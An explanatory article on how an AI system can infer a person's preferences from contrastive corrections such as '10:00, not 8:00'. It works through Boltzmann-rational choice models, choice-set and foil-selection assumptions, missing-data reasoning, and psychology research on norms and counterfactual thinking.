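# What a person's choice of alternative reveals about reward when they correct an AI

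## What is a contrastive correction, and how does a machine learn from one?

A contrastive correction is feedback in which a person rejects something an AI system did and names or shows an alternative. For example, if an assistant program books a meeting for 8:00, its user might answer, "10:00, not 8:00." People also correct robots this way without speaking, by pushing a robot's arm onto another path.

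If the assistant only moves the meeting, it may well book 8:00 again next week. Researchers in reward inference, the estimation of what a person wants from what they do, say or choose, would like the assistant to also treat the reply as evidence about which hours the user prefers and how strongly. How much it should infer depends on why she said 10:00. That may be the best hour of her day, the hour when this meeting usually happens, or just the first free slot she thought of. Philosophers and psychologists have long studied how people contrast one thing with another, and computer scientists have developed ways to infer preferences from choices, but the two groups have mostly worked separately.

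### Fact and foil

The vocabulary comes from research on explanation. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from the social sciences and found wide agreement that people who ask "Why P?" want to know "Why P rather than Q?", even when they leave Q unsaid. Miller takes the terms for P and Q from the philosopher Peter Lipton. P, which happened, is the "fact", and Q, which did not, is the "foil". In the calendar example, 8:00 is the fact and 10:00 is the foil.

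One fact can have any number of foils. When Elizabeth opens a door, someone may wonder why she did not leave it closed, why she did not open the window, or why Michael did not open the door for her. "She was hot" explains why she did not leave the door closed, but not why she opened it instead of turning on the air conditioning, because being hot is a reason to do either.

The best-known case is a joke. Someone asks the American bank robber Willie Sutton why he robs banks, and he answers, "because that's where the money is." As Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, explain it, the questioner wanted to know why he robbed banks rather than leaving them alone, and Sutton answered as if the foil were robbing somewhere else. (Sutton denied ever having said it, according to O'Toole (2013), in *I rob banks because that's where the money is*, who traced the line back to January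 1951.)

A change of foil can also change which explanation is correct. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton describes a famine in India that a peasant blames on drought and a World Health Organization official blames on the government for storing too little food. They need not disagree, because the drought may explain why the famine came this year rather than in other years, while the lack of stored food may explain why it came to India rather than to other countries.

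Lipton gives two reasons for naming a specific foil instead of just asking "why did this happen?" The first is that there are too many ways for a thing not to happen. If Johnson won a race, we can't say what would have been different had he lost until we specify that he lost to Christie. Lipton borrows a phrase for this from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel, saying that the foil supplies a "limited negation". The second reason is that a foil holds fixed whatever it shares with the fact. Both reasons apply to corrections. If the user only rejects 8:00, the assistant still has the rest of the day to choose from, whereas asking for 10:00 leaves one slot. And since the 10:00 meeting is otherwise the same, the user has made no complaint about the room, the guests or the length.

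Miller defines the foil as the case that the questioner expected instead of the fact. Someone who hears a why-question usually has to guess the foil, but a person making a correction states it, and the listener must instead guess why the person chose it. A user who says "10:00, not 8:00" may be naming the hour she expected or the hour she wants, and those can differ.

### Rewards, choices and beliefs

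To learn from the reply, a machine needs to represent what the user wants. It usually does this with a reward function, a rule that gives each possible behaviour a number, higher for behaviour the user wants more. These numbers stand in for the user's preferences. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) assumes for this that the user can rank any two options and that the rankings never form a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

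Roboticists often build the reward function as a weighted sum of features. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot arm that carries a coffee mug from a cabinet down to a table. The features include whether the mug is upright and how far it is from the table. The weights set how much each feature matters, and only the person knows them, so a push on the arm is evidence about the weights. An arm that treats the push as a disturbance returns to its old path as soon as the person lets go, but one that uses the push to revise its estimate of the weights will stay closer to this table and to the next one it passes. This is the practical reason to estimate a reward function instead of just obeying the push.

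For the meeting, take four slots and three candidate reward functions, with invented numbers:

| Candidate | 8:00 | 9:00 | 10:00 | 11:00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early bird | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Late starter | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Mid-morning person | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The assistant starts by giving each candidate a probability of one third. It then uses Bayesian updating to revise these probabilities, multiplying each candidate's probability by the probability that a user with that reward function would have given this feedback, and rescaling the results so that they add up to one. The assistant needs a model of how people choose to calculate the probability of the feedback.

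A user who always picked the best option would make this easy, but people hurry and misjudge. In Boltzmann-rational choice, better options are more likely without being certain, and an option's probability rises exponentially with its reward:

P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′)), where the sum runs over every option c′ in C

Here c is the option the person picked, r is the reward function, and C is the choice set, the options the learner assumes she picked from. The parameter β measures how reliably she picks the best option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows without limit she always chooses the best. Her chance of picking each option depends only on the differences in reward between them. If there are two options and one has a reward two points higher, she picks it 88 per cent of the time when β is 1 and 99.8 per cent of the time when β is 3.

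Zeng and colleagues derive this curve by assuming that the person compares options by their reward plus a random error, and that the errors follow a Gumbel distribution. For two options, this gives the formula above, known as the Bradley-Terry model. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, start instead from Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for what is good enough. They fix how far the person's choice falls short of the best on average, then look for the distribution that makes no further assumption about her. That distribution is the Boltzmann formula, and a bigger shortfall means a smaller β. Both derivations show what follows from an assumption about human error, so neither is evidence that people choose this way. Both also take the list of options as given.

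Now suppose the person can choose only between 8:00 and 10:00, with β at 1. The late starter and the mid-morning person both prefer 10:00 by two points, so each would say "10:00" with probability 0.88. The early bird would say it with probability 0.12. After hearing "10:00", the assistant puts 6 per cent on the early bird and 47 per cent on each of the other two, so the answer nearly rules out the early bird but doesn't distinguish between the others.

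### Corrections as reward-rational choices

Most feedback comes from actions such as pushing a robot, talking to it or switching it off, rather than from choosing between two options. Jeon and colleagues proposed that a learner can treat all these actions as choices, often from options that nobody has listed, and they call such feedback a reward-rational choice.

Their method needs a choice set, which contains the options open to the person, and a grounding function, which maps each option to robot behaviour. The grounding function is necessary because a reward function can score behaviour but not a shove or a sentence. For example, a person can press an off switch or leave it alone. Pressing it corresponds to the robot's path so far, followed by standing still, and leaving it alone corresponds to the path the robot had planned. The robot can score both paths, so if the person presses the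 switch, it concludes that they probably preferred the path that stops. With ψ for the grounding function, the probability of option c is proportional to exp(β · r(ψ(c))), and Bayesian updating works as before.

Jeon and colleagues apply the recipe to corrections in more than one way. In one, which they call an improvement, the choice set holds only the robot's own behaviour and the person's replacement for it. The meeting calculation used this kind of choice set, so it implied that 10:00 is probably better than 8:00 but nothing about any other hour. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, use the same two-item model but call it a correction. When the person is perfectly reliable and the reward function is a weighted sum of features, each such piece of feedback reduces to a single constraint: the new behaviour's features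 minus the old behaviour's, multiplied by the weights and summed, must not be negative. Features that the two behaviours share cancel out, which is the algebraic form of Lipton's point about holding things fixed.

Wang (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, similarly assumes only that a corrected path is more acceptable than the path it replaces, not that it is the one the person would like most. Wang applies this assumption to 876 corrections from 120 people.

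Jeon and colleagues reserve the word "correction" for a stronger reading. When a person pushes a moving robot arm, the choice set contains every displacement she could have given it at that moment. The grounding function smoothly bends the planned path through the new point, keeping its two ends fixed. The learner then treats her push as better than all the pushes she did not make, including harder ones, softer ones and ones in another direction.

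In the calendar example, this means the assistant compares 10:00 with 9:00 and 11:00 as well as with 8:00. A late starter would more likely have said 11:00, and the formula gives her only a 24 per cent chance of saying 10:00, against 53 per cent for the mid-morning person and 9 per cent for the early bird. The assistant therefore assigns a probability of 62 per cent to the mid-morning person, 28 per cent to the late starter and 10 per cent to the early bird. Under the two-item reading, which compared 10:00 only with 8:00, the mid-morning person and the late starter were equally likely.

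Since this user spoke, the choice set could also consist of sentences. Jeon and colleagues ground a sentence to all the behaviours consistent with it, each equally likely, and let it compete with the other sentences that the person might have used. Their example is "Do not go into the water". A robot that never moves complies with it, but a person who wanted the robot to stay put would have said so. By the same reasoning, a user happy with any later hour could have said "later". (They suggest that even the decision to speak, rather than reach for the off switch, carries information.)

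Sometimes the person signals disapproval without naming an alternative. The choice set is then reward or punishment. Reward corresponds to what the robot did, and punishment to the behaviour the person expected, which the robot may never have seen. A bare "no" therefore compares what the robot did with an unstated foil, much like the one in a why-question. If the user had expected 10:00, the calculation is the same as for an improvement, except that the assistant has to guess that time.

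Jeon and colleagues base this reading on an experiment by MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. Online participants trained a virtual dog to reach a goal as fast as possible without stepping on green cells. The experimenters told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. The dog behaved accordingly for two rounds. In the third, every dog took the "alright" route, which avoided the green cells but was longer than necessary. Participants scored each step from −50 to 50. The average score for the first step of the third round was 9.8 among participants who had watched a bad dog, −18.3 among those who had watched an alright dog and −10.8 among those who had watched a good one.

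People praised or blamed the same step depending on what they had seen before. It is less clear whether they were comparing it with what they expected. Participants who had watched the alright route twice had good reason to expect it again, so if expectation were their only standard, they should have been indifferent. Instead they punished it, and the experiment found no reliable difference between them and the people who had watched a good dog. They may have been comparing the dog's behavior with the route they had set out to teach, or with the progress they hoped their training had produced. In either case, the foil was closer to what they wanted than to what they predicted.

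In all of these readings, the learner has to assume a choice set, the options the person was choosing from. Jeon and colleagues warn that when the set is unstated, the learner may get it wrong and infer a worse reward function. Zeng and colleagues count the need to know every available option as a limitation of such models. In the meeting example, the assistant's confidence that the user was a mid-morning person rose from 47 to 62 per cent only because it assumed she had considered and rejected 9:00 and 11:00. If she named the hour when her team always meets, she may not have considered any others. The assistant does not know her foil-selection rule, the process that led her from this booking, in this situation and with her preferences, to 10:00 rather than some other hour.

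## How much does one correction reveal, and why does the source of the alternative matter?

A hypothetical example shows how much the foil-selection rule can change what an assistant learns from the reply "10:00, not 8:00".

Meetings can start at 8:00, 10:00 or 14:00, and the assistant has booked 8:00. It is considering two reward functions:

| Hypothesis | 8:00 | 10:00 | 14:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
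| A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Hypotheses A and B both rank 8:00 last and differ only in whether the user prefers to meet at 10:00 (A) or 14:00 (B). The assistant initially gives each a probability of one half, and β is 1.

### Three readings of one reply

Suppose the user compared 10:00 only with 8:00. Under the Boltzmann formula, an A user prefers 10:00 with probability e²/(e² + 1), or 0.88, and a B user with probability e/(e + 1), or 0.73. Either user would probably have made this correction, so it is only weak evidence for A. The odds on A rise from 1 to 0.88/0.73, about 1.2, which raises the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.55.

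If she instead looked over all three slots and named the best, 10:00 also had to beat 14:00. The denominator of the formula becomes 1 + e + e², or 11.1, under both hypotheses. An A user says "10:00" with probability 0.67 and a B user with probability 0.24. The odds on A are multiplied by e, about 2.7, and the probability of A rises to 0.73.

Under a third rule, only one alternative occurs to her. It is 10:00 in 90 per cent of cases and 14:00 in the other 10 per cent, whatever she prefers, perhaps because her team usually meets at 10:00. She compares that hour with 8:00 and speaks only if it seems better. With s(q) for the probability that alternative q comes to mind, its salience, the likelihood is:

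P(she says q | r) = s(q) · σ(r(q) − r(8:00)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The σ term is the two-option Boltzmann formula again. An A user says "10:00" with probability 0.9 × 0.88 = 0.79 and "14:00" with probability 0.1 × 0.73 = 0.07, so she speaks up after 87 per cent of such bookings. A B user says "10:00" with probability 0.66 and "14:00" with probability 0.09, so she speaks up after 75 per cent.

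Suppose also that the assistant learns from a file of corrections and never sees the bookings she let stand. It then needs the probability that she names 10:00, given that she made a correction. That is 0.79/0.87 = 0.92 for an A user and 0.66/0.75 = 0.88 for a B user. The probability of A moves only to 0.51.

| Reading of "10:00, not 8:00" | Likelihood under A | Likelihood under B | Probability of A afterwards | Gain in bits |
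|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than 8:00 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.006 |
| Best of the three slots | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.73 | 0.16 |
| Salient and better than 8:00, corrections only | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.0003 |

Two equally likely hypotheses leave one bit of uncertainty, as much as a coin toss, and the last column shows how much of that bit the reply removes. The reply removes about 26 times as much uncertainty under the best-of-three reading as under the comparison, and over 600 times as much as under the third reading.

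An unusual reply would reveal more. Under the third reading, "14:00, not 8:00" makes up 8 per cent of an A user's corrections and 12 per cent of a B user's. That reply lowers the probability of A to 0.42, a gain of 0.02 bits, about 80 times the gain from "10:00".

### When the learner can ignore the rule

If the third rule still holds but the assistant logs every booking, including those that drew no reply, it no longer has to condition on her having spoken and can use 0.79 and 0.66 directly. Both contain the factor 0.9, which cancels when the assistant compares A with B, leaving 0.88 against 0.73, the same as in the comparison reading. The result would be the same if 10:00 came to mind only 5 per cent of the time. For this reply, the assistant doesn't need to know why she thought of 10:00.

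The factor fails to cancel when the assistant discards the silences, because it then divides by the user's overall chance of speaking:

P(she says q | she spoke, r) = s(q) · σ(r(q) − r(8:00)) / Σ s(q′) · σ(r(q′) − r(8:00))

The sum runs over every alternative that might have come to mind, so it includes all the saliences, and it differs between A and B. An A user makes corrections more often, because the hour she usually thinks of is also her favourite. The fact that a correction was made therefore favours A by a factor of 0.87/0.75, or 1.16, and its content contributes a further factor of 1.04. Multiplied together, these give the 1.2 of the comparison reading, but a file of corrections preserves only the 1.04.

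Statisticians call this a missing-data problem. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, gave two conditions under which a Bayesian may ignore the process that makes data go missing. First, the data must be "missing at random", meaning that the probability of the observed pattern of gaps, given the observed values, does not depend on the missing values. Second, the parameter that governs the gaps must be "distinct" from the parameter of interest.

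Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) set out the proof in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*. Under the first condition, the probability of the gaps is a separate factor in the likelihood. For Bayesian inference, they state the second condition as prior independence, which means that learning how the gaps arise must not by itself change what one believes about the quantity of interest. The posterior is then the same whether or not one models the gaps. They also point out that authors have used "missing at random" for two different conditions, one concerning only the gaps that occurred and the other concerning all the gaps that might have occurred. Bayesian updating on a given record requires only the condition on the gaps that occurred.

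To apply this to corrections, imagine that the user could judge whether each alternative seems better than 8:00. She judges only one, so the other verdicts are missing. If salience picks that alternative without regard to the verdicts, they are missing at random. If salience is also unrelated to her rewards, the parameters are distinct. If we discard the cases where she says nothing, the verdicts are no longer missing at random, because only the "yes" verdicts remain in the data.

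Even with a complete log, the assistant knows after a silence that the verdict was "no" but not which hour it concerned. Seaman and colleagues mention "coarsened" data, a generalisation of missing data in which the observer learns only a set that contains the true value, as when doctors know that a patient survived past a certain date but not for how long. A silence is coarse in this way, so its likelihood averages over the hours she might have had in mind, weighted by salience. The foil-selection rule therefore cancels from the likelihood of every spoken correction but remains in that of every silence, unless the assistant knows what she was considering.

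The conditions can easily fail, for example because people may think more readily of the hours they like. If 10:00 comes to mind 90 per cent of the time for an A user but only 50 per cent for a B user, answering "10:00" multiplies the odds on A by 2.2 instead of 1.2, because having thought of 10:00 is now also evidence for A.

The user may also consider the other hour whenever the first one she thinks of seems no better than 8:00. Hearing "14:00" then halves the odds on A, whereas under the one-alternative rule it cuts them by only 17 per cent. The drop is larger because "14:00" now usually means that she thought of 10:00 first and rejected it.

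### Weak and strong sampling

Psychologists who study how people learn concepts from examples have run into the same difficulty. *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization* (Navarro, Dry and Lee, 2012) compares two assumptions a learner can make about where an example came from. Under weak sampling, the example turned up for reasons unrelated to the concept, and the learner found out that it belongs. The example rules out any concept that excludes it and leaves the relative odds of the others unchanged. Under strong sampling, the example was drawn from the concept itself. If a concept h has |h| equally likely members, the example had a probability of 1/|h|, so the learner should favour smaller concepts.

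Suppose there are nine hourly slots, and a user finds either two acceptable (10:00 and 11:00) or six (10:00 to 15:00). The assistant learns that 10:00 is acceptable. Under weak sampling, the odds between the two hypotheses don't change. Under strong sampling, they triple in favour of the smaller set.

A user who names the best of all the slots is close to strong sampling, since her preferences generate the foil. A user who checks whatever hour comes to mind is close to weak sampling, provided that the assistant is also shown the hours she rejects. If it is shown only the hours she accepts, weak sampling becomes strong sampling, because an hour drawn at random from all nine and reported only if acceptable is equally likely to be any of the acceptable ones. Each then has probability 1/|h|, as before. The sum in the denominator of the corrections-only formula corresponds to |h|, with each hour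 weighted by its salience.

Hayes, Banner and colleagues (2019), in *Selective sampling and inductive inference*, tested whether people notice such filters. In their first experiment, 100 students imagined they were scientists exploring an island. Everyone saw the same 20 small birds, all with "plaxium blood", and judged whether other animals would have it too. Some students read that the expedition had time to sample only small birds. Others read that the sample contained only animals that had passed a screening test for plaxium blood. The screened sample should make a careful reasoner doubt that other animals have the property, because if they did, some of them should have been in the sample. When only small birds were eligible, the absence of other animals is not evidence about whether they have it.

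In all four of the paper's experiments, people extended the property to fewer animals when the sample had come through a screening test. For the calendar assistant, 14:00 is like an animal missing from the sample. Its absence from a long file of corrections is evidence against the user preferring it if the user was reasonably likely to think of it. If the user hardly ever thinks of that hour, the assistant should expect its absence whatever the user prefers, which is why the third reading changed the probability of A so little.

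The participants in these studies played the learner, which is the machine's role in a correction. The results therefore show that people can account for a filter when they interpret examples, but they don't show how people choose a foil.

A learner can also take a position between the two extremes. Navarro and colleagues let each example be strongly sampled with probability θ and weakly sampled otherwise, so its likelihood is θ/|h| + (1 − θ)/|X|, where |X| is the number of all possible items. At θ = 0.5, the three-to-one shift in the nine-slot example shrinks to 2.2 to one. They suggest that this caution makes sense when observations overlap. For example, someone who learns about the strength of beer from four Australian beers, two of them the same brand, has fewer than four independent samples. In their two experiments, most people generalised as if they assumed a mixture, though the proportions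 varied widely between people. An assistant could likewise mix the best-of-three rule and the salience rule. If it gave each rule equal probability, "10:00" would multiply the odds on A by 1.6.

### What a silence is worth

When the log includes every booking, the assistant can also learn from the times when the user says nothing. Under the salience rule, an A user lets an 8:00 booking stand 13 per cent of the time and a B user 25 per cent, because the hour that usually comes to mind is only mildly attractive to a B user. One silence therefore lowers the probability of A from 0.50 to 0.35, a gain of 0.07 bits, which is eleven times what the assistant gets from a spoken "10:00".

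How much a silence means depends on what the person does when she is satisfied and when she is not. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014), in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, wrote this down for trainers who reward or punish a learner's actions. The trainer misjudges an action with probability ε. She stays silent with probability μ⁺ after an action that she thinks correct and with probability μ⁻ after one that she thinks wrong. This gives:

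P(silence | correct action) = (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻

P(silence | wrong action) = εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻

If μ⁺ and μ⁻ are equal, silence is equally likely after a correct action and a wrong one, so it carries no information. If ε is 0.1 and the trainer punishes every mistake but never praises, silence is nine times as likely after a correct action as after a wrong one. The ratio is reversed for a trainer who praises every correct action but never punishes.

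Loftin and colleagues also built a learner that estimates μ⁺ and μ⁻ while learning, using the situations in which explicit feedback has already made the right action clear. They asked volunteers, many of whom had trained dogs, to teach an animated dog to chase rats out of a cornfield. The learner that estimated μ⁺ and μ⁻ learned the whole task in 50 per cent of sessions. One that assumed the two values were equal, and so learned nothing from silence, did so in 23 per cent. This is good evidence that silence can help a learner, at least when each situation has a single right action. A calendar user, by contrast, has degrees of preference, and her silence may mean that 8:00 is good, that it is tolerable, or that she never looked.

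The last possibility makes silence much weaker evidence. If the user in the example reads only three bookings in ten, an A user is silent 74 per cent of the time and a B user 78 per cent, so one silence lowers the probability of A only from 0.50 to 0.49. *When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (2017) explains in Bayesian terms that what people should infer from something not happening depends on how strongly they expected it to happen.

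Some feedback has the opposite default. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) considers chatbot users who copy an answer when they like it. People often copy answers to factual questions but rarely copy anything from casual conversation, however much they enjoyed it, so a system that treats uncopied answers as bad can mistake good answers for bad ones.

A learner's assumption about how the user selects a foil also affects what it decides to ask. Jeon and colleagues propose that a robot request whichever type of feedback it expects to be most informative. In their tests, demonstrations were the best choice at first, and comparisons were best later, for fine-tuning. To decide this way, the calendar assistant would average the information gain over everything the user might do after a booking, including nothing. The average is 0.15 bits per booking under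 the best-of-three rule, and 0.019 under the salience rule if silences are counted and the user reads every booking. An assistant that wrongly assumed the first rule would overestimate the information it would get by waiting for corrections nearly eightfold, and might not ask the user directly about 10:00 and 14:00.

### How the error grows

One overconfident update does little damage, but repeating the same mistake causes trouble. Suppose B is true, so the user would most like to meet at 14:00, and salience determines the foil as before. The assistant believes she always names the best of the three slots.

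| What the user does | Actual frequency | Assistant's prediction if A is true | Assistant's prediction if B is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says "10:00" | 66% | 67% | 24% |
| Says "14:00" | 9% | 24% | 67% |
| Lets 8:00 stand | 25% | 9% | 9% |

Each "10:00" multiplies the odds on A by about 2.7, so five of them bring the odds to about 148 to 1 in favour of the false hypothesis. The chance that this user's first five corrections all name 10:00 is 53 per cent. A "14:00" divides the odds by the same factor, but she says it only once for every seven or eight times that she says "10:00". Silences leave the odds unchanged, because the assistant expects them equally often under both hypotheses. More data therefore tends to make the assistant more certain of the false hypothesis.

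The user still benefits, because every correction moves a meeting from an hour worth 0 to one worth 1 or, occasionally, 2. She loses out when the assistant becomes certain that 10:00 is her favourite, starts booking it unprompted, and stops considering the hour worth 2. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) describe the same error in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. In their example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts because she never noticed the cheap packet, and a robot concludes that she likes paying more.

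The more cautious comparison reading also favours the wrong answer if the assistant discards silences. Each "10:00" then multiplies the odds on A by 1.2, so 27 more "10:00"s than "14:00"s produce the same odds of 148 to 1. An assistant that counts the silences and knows the 90:10 split moves slowly towards B, the correct answer, and would need about 90 bookings, on average, to become equally confident in it.

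Economists have a remedy when the salience is known or can be estimated. Chen, Fuh and Tsai (2026), in *Learning Preference from Observed Rankings*, study customers of an online wine shop. Customers can't choose wines they have never come across, so well-known wines dominate the data, and a model that doesn't account for this will overestimate how much customers like them. Chen and colleagues estimate the probability that each pair of wines is under consideration, and they divide each observed comparison's weight by that probability.

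The same step works for the B user. She says "10:00" after 66 per cent of bookings and "14:00" after 9 per cent. Dividing by saliences of 0.9 and 0.1 gives 73 and 88 per cent, which are a B user's chances of finding each hour better than 8:00. These figures again show her preference for 14:00. However, each "14:00" now counts nine times as much as a "10:00", so a few stray remarks can change the estimate substantially. Weighting also cannot recover an hour that never comes to mind.

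### Whether replies alone can reveal the rule

The assistant cannot always learn the saliences from the replies alone. In the table above, the user lets 8:00 stand far more often than the best-of-three rule allows, so an assistant that checked its predictions would eventually see that something was wrong, but finding out what is wrong is harder. Suppose an A user thinks of 10:00 in 75 per cent of cases and 14:00 in 12 per cent, while in the remaining 13 per cent she thinks of no alternative and says nothing. She finds 10:00 better than 8:00 with probability 0.88 and 14:00 better than 8:00 with probability 0.73. So she says "10:00" after 66 per cent of bookings, "14:00" after 9 per cent, and nothing after 25 per cent. The B user replies with the same frequencies, so the assistant could not distinguish the two women by their replies, however many times it booked 8:00, even though they want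 different things.

Earlier work examined whether a known model of human irrationality helps or hurts reward inference. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) examines whether behaviour can identify that model, and treats this as the first question for any learner that tries to allow for human bias.

Chatbot ratings are a simpler version of the same problem. Suppose 1,000 conversations bring 10 thumbs-up and 30 thumbs-down. Perhaps a quarter of the conversations went well and 4 per cent of all users responded. Or perhaps 90 per cent went well, and 30 per cent of the unhappy users responded but only about 1 per cent of the happy ones. Both accounts fit perfectly, because there are three unknowns (the share of conversations that went well and the response rates of happy and unhappy users) and only two counts.

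Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, simulated lopsided feedback on a public dataset, using GPT-4's scores as a stand-in for true quality. The plain average of the ratings missed the true quality by 25 to 43 percentage points. Bayesian models that began with only vague assumptions about response rates still missed by 22 to 33 points. When the researchers added rough knowledge of how often thumbs-up arrive and how far thumbs-down outnumber them, but assumed nothing about quality itself, the error fell to between 4 and 13 points.

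Their feedback was simulated, and a thumbs-up or thumbs-down doesn't specify an alternative, so the figures don't transfer to corrections. The remedy may still apply, because modest outside knowledge about how people respond was enough to make the problem solvable. For the calendar assistant, that would mean knowing how often people think of 10:00 and 14:00 when they see a meeting at 8:00.

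## Do people name the alternative they expected, or the one closest to what happened?

One proposal, the salience view, is that the event itself brings a foil such as 10:00 to the user's mind, either because she is surprised not to have got it or because it differs only slightly from what she got. If so, her wishes play no direct part in picking 10:00.

### How an event brings alternatives to mind

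The view goes back to *Norm Theory*, by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller (1986). (A different Miller surveyed research on explanation.) They use "norm" to mean the set of alternatives against which someone judges an event, not a rule about right and wrong. Their main proposal is that people put this set together after the event. What happened reminds them of similar occasions and prompts them to imagine other versions of it, and some of these alternatives come to mind more strongly than others.

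Kahneman and Miller define the normality of a feature's value as its availability divided by that of the most available value. Availability is how strongly a value comes to mind in total. If 10:00 is the most available meeting time in a user's memory, and is five times as available as 8:00, then 10:00 has a normality of 1 and 8:00 a normality of 0.2. Unlike probabilities, these numbers need not add up to one, so a few vivid memories of 14:00 meetings would make 14:00 more normal without making 10:00 less normal.

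Surprise doesn't require a prediction. Someone who knows that Marty loved his aunt and shows his feelings easily may be surprised when he doesn't cry at her funeral, even if Marty rarely cries and nobody else there is crying. In another example, two men reach the airport half an hour late for different flights. One flight left on time, and the other was delayed and left five minutes ago. Both men expected to miss their planes, yet 96 per cent of 138 respondents thought the man who missed his by five minutes would be more upset.

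This matters for corrections because people also complain about things they expected. After ten bookings at 8:00, the user expects an eleventh but may still object to it. If foils were simply failed predictions, she would have no foil to offer.

Kahneman and Miller also argue that when people imagine alternatives to an event, they vary some features and hold others fixed, and that the fixed ones tend to be those that define what kind of event it was. The user who asked for 10:00 didn't complain about the room, but she may have taken it for granted, so an assistant should be slow to read her silence about it as approval.

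What a person takes for granted depends partly on what she remembers. Kahneman and Miller borrow a case from the legal philosophers Hart and Honoré, in which a man with a stomach ulcer gets indigestion after eating parsnips. His wife blames the parsnips and his doctor blames the ulcer. The wife compares today with the many days she remembers when he had the ulcer and felt fine, while the doctor compares him with other people. Two calendar users with identical preferences could likewise name different hours because they remember different weeks.

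An unpublished study that Dale Miller presented in 1981 shows how easily an observer can mistake such a difference for something deeper. When asked why they had gone into nursing, student nurses tended to mention the merits of the profession, while graduate nurses were more likely to mention their own qualities, such as liking people. The two groups had apparently been answering different questions, because the difference vanished when the question named a foil. Most people in both groups talked about nursing when asked why they chose it rather than another profession, and mainly about themselves when asked why they chose it when most of their friends had not.

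### What people change when they imagine things differently

Psychologists have studied which alternatives people think of by asking them to "undo" a bad outcome. In the best-known experiment, which Kahneman and Miller recount, Mr Jones is on his way home from work when a driver runs a red light and kills him. In one version, he had left at his usual time but taken an unusual route, and in the other he had left unusually early and taken his usual route. Participants completed his family's thought, "If only..." Of the answers that mentioned time or route, over 80 per cent changed the unusual one back to normal.

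In a related effect, people regret a misfortune more when it follows from unusual behaviour. *The impact of past behaviour normality on regret* (2018) reports that three classic experiments on this effect replicated with 684 participants.

When imagining how events could have gone differently, people also prefer to change what someone could have controlled. Byrne (2026) reviews this work in *Imaginative Thought* and gives the example of a woman who picks one of two sealed envelopes, finds a hard multiplication inside, and fails to solve it in her head within 30 seconds. People who read the story tend to say "if only she had chosen the other envelope" rather than "if only she had been given a pen". Branchini, Capitani and colleagues (2021), in *Opposites in Reasoning Processes*, describe the pattern as uncontrollable events becoming controllable, but Byrne more accurately says that people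 change controllable events more often than uncontrollable ones.

If these habits governed corrections, people would mostly ask an AI to do the usual thing, and a learner would find out what is usual instead of what people want. However, in the story of Mr Jones, the usual route is also the one he would have survived. Dixon and Byrne (2011), in *"If Only" Counterfactual Thoughts About Exceptional Actions*, used a card game to separate the usual action from the one with the better outcome. Peter usually bets €10, but this time he bets €20 and loses. Some opponents drop out when the stakes are high, so the size of his bet determines whom he plays against. Participants wrote in their own words how Peter might think things could have gone differently.

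When Peter would have lost whatever he bet, his usual €10 would at least have lost him less. In that case, 43 per cent of participants wrote that he should have made his usual bet, and 10 per cent that he should have bet €30. In another version, a €30 bet would have driven out the one opponent with better cards, and Peter would have won. Now 67 per cent named the €30 bet and only 10 per cent the usual one. (These figures are for participants who had not first been asked to explain which bet was best.)

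This helps reward inference, since people wrote the alternatives themselves and mostly chose one that would have turned out better. But they judged what was better after they knew the result. Only 6 per cent of the participants whom Dixon and Byrne asked before the game ended called €30 the best decision. Someone who says "you should have bet €30" has shown that she wants to win, but not that she wants larger bets next time. Similarly, if a late train makes the user miss her 8:00 meeting and she says "10:00, not 8:00", the assistant shouldn't conclude that she wants every meeting at 10:00.

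Most of this evidence comes from people reading stories, and a reader's position differs from a user's. In eight studies, *Postdecisional counterfactual thinking by actors and readers* (2007) compared readers with people who had made the same choice and failed themselves. Readers imagined choosing a different problem, whereas the people who had failed imagined changes to features of the problem. *Counterfactual thoughts about experienced, observed, and narrated events* (Pighin, Byrne and colleagues, 2011) added a third group, who watched someone else choose the harder of two tasks and fail. Like the people who had attempted the task, these observers thought about other ways to solve it.

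A user who watches an AI work is an observer, so she will probably suggest another way of doing the job before she suggests a different job. If the AI schedules a meeting, her correction helps it learn how she wants meetings scheduled, but is weak evidence of whether she wanted that meeting at all.

### Closeness and plausibility

The other half of the salience view is that people name whichever alternative is closest to what happened. For Kahneman and Miller, an alternative is close if it differs from what happened only in features that are easy to change, such as five minutes of traffic. Philosophers more often use closeness to mean overall similarity. *Counterfactual Plausibility and Comparative Similarity* (Stanley, Stewart and De Brigard, 2017) traces this idea to David Lewis, who argued that people judge whether something might have happened by comparing an imagined world in which it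 did with the actual one.

De Brigard, Henne and Stanley (2021), in *Perceived similarity of imagined possible worlds affects judgments of counterfactual plausibility*, tested the idea in seven studies with 6,405 participants. The more similar to reality an imagined world seemed, the more plausible people found the event in it. People who focused on the differences between the two worlds saw them as less similar and tended to find the imagined event less plausible, while focusing on what the worlds shared had the opposite effect. So if the assistant's screen highlights everything that would have to move to free up 10:00, that time may seem a less plausible alternative.

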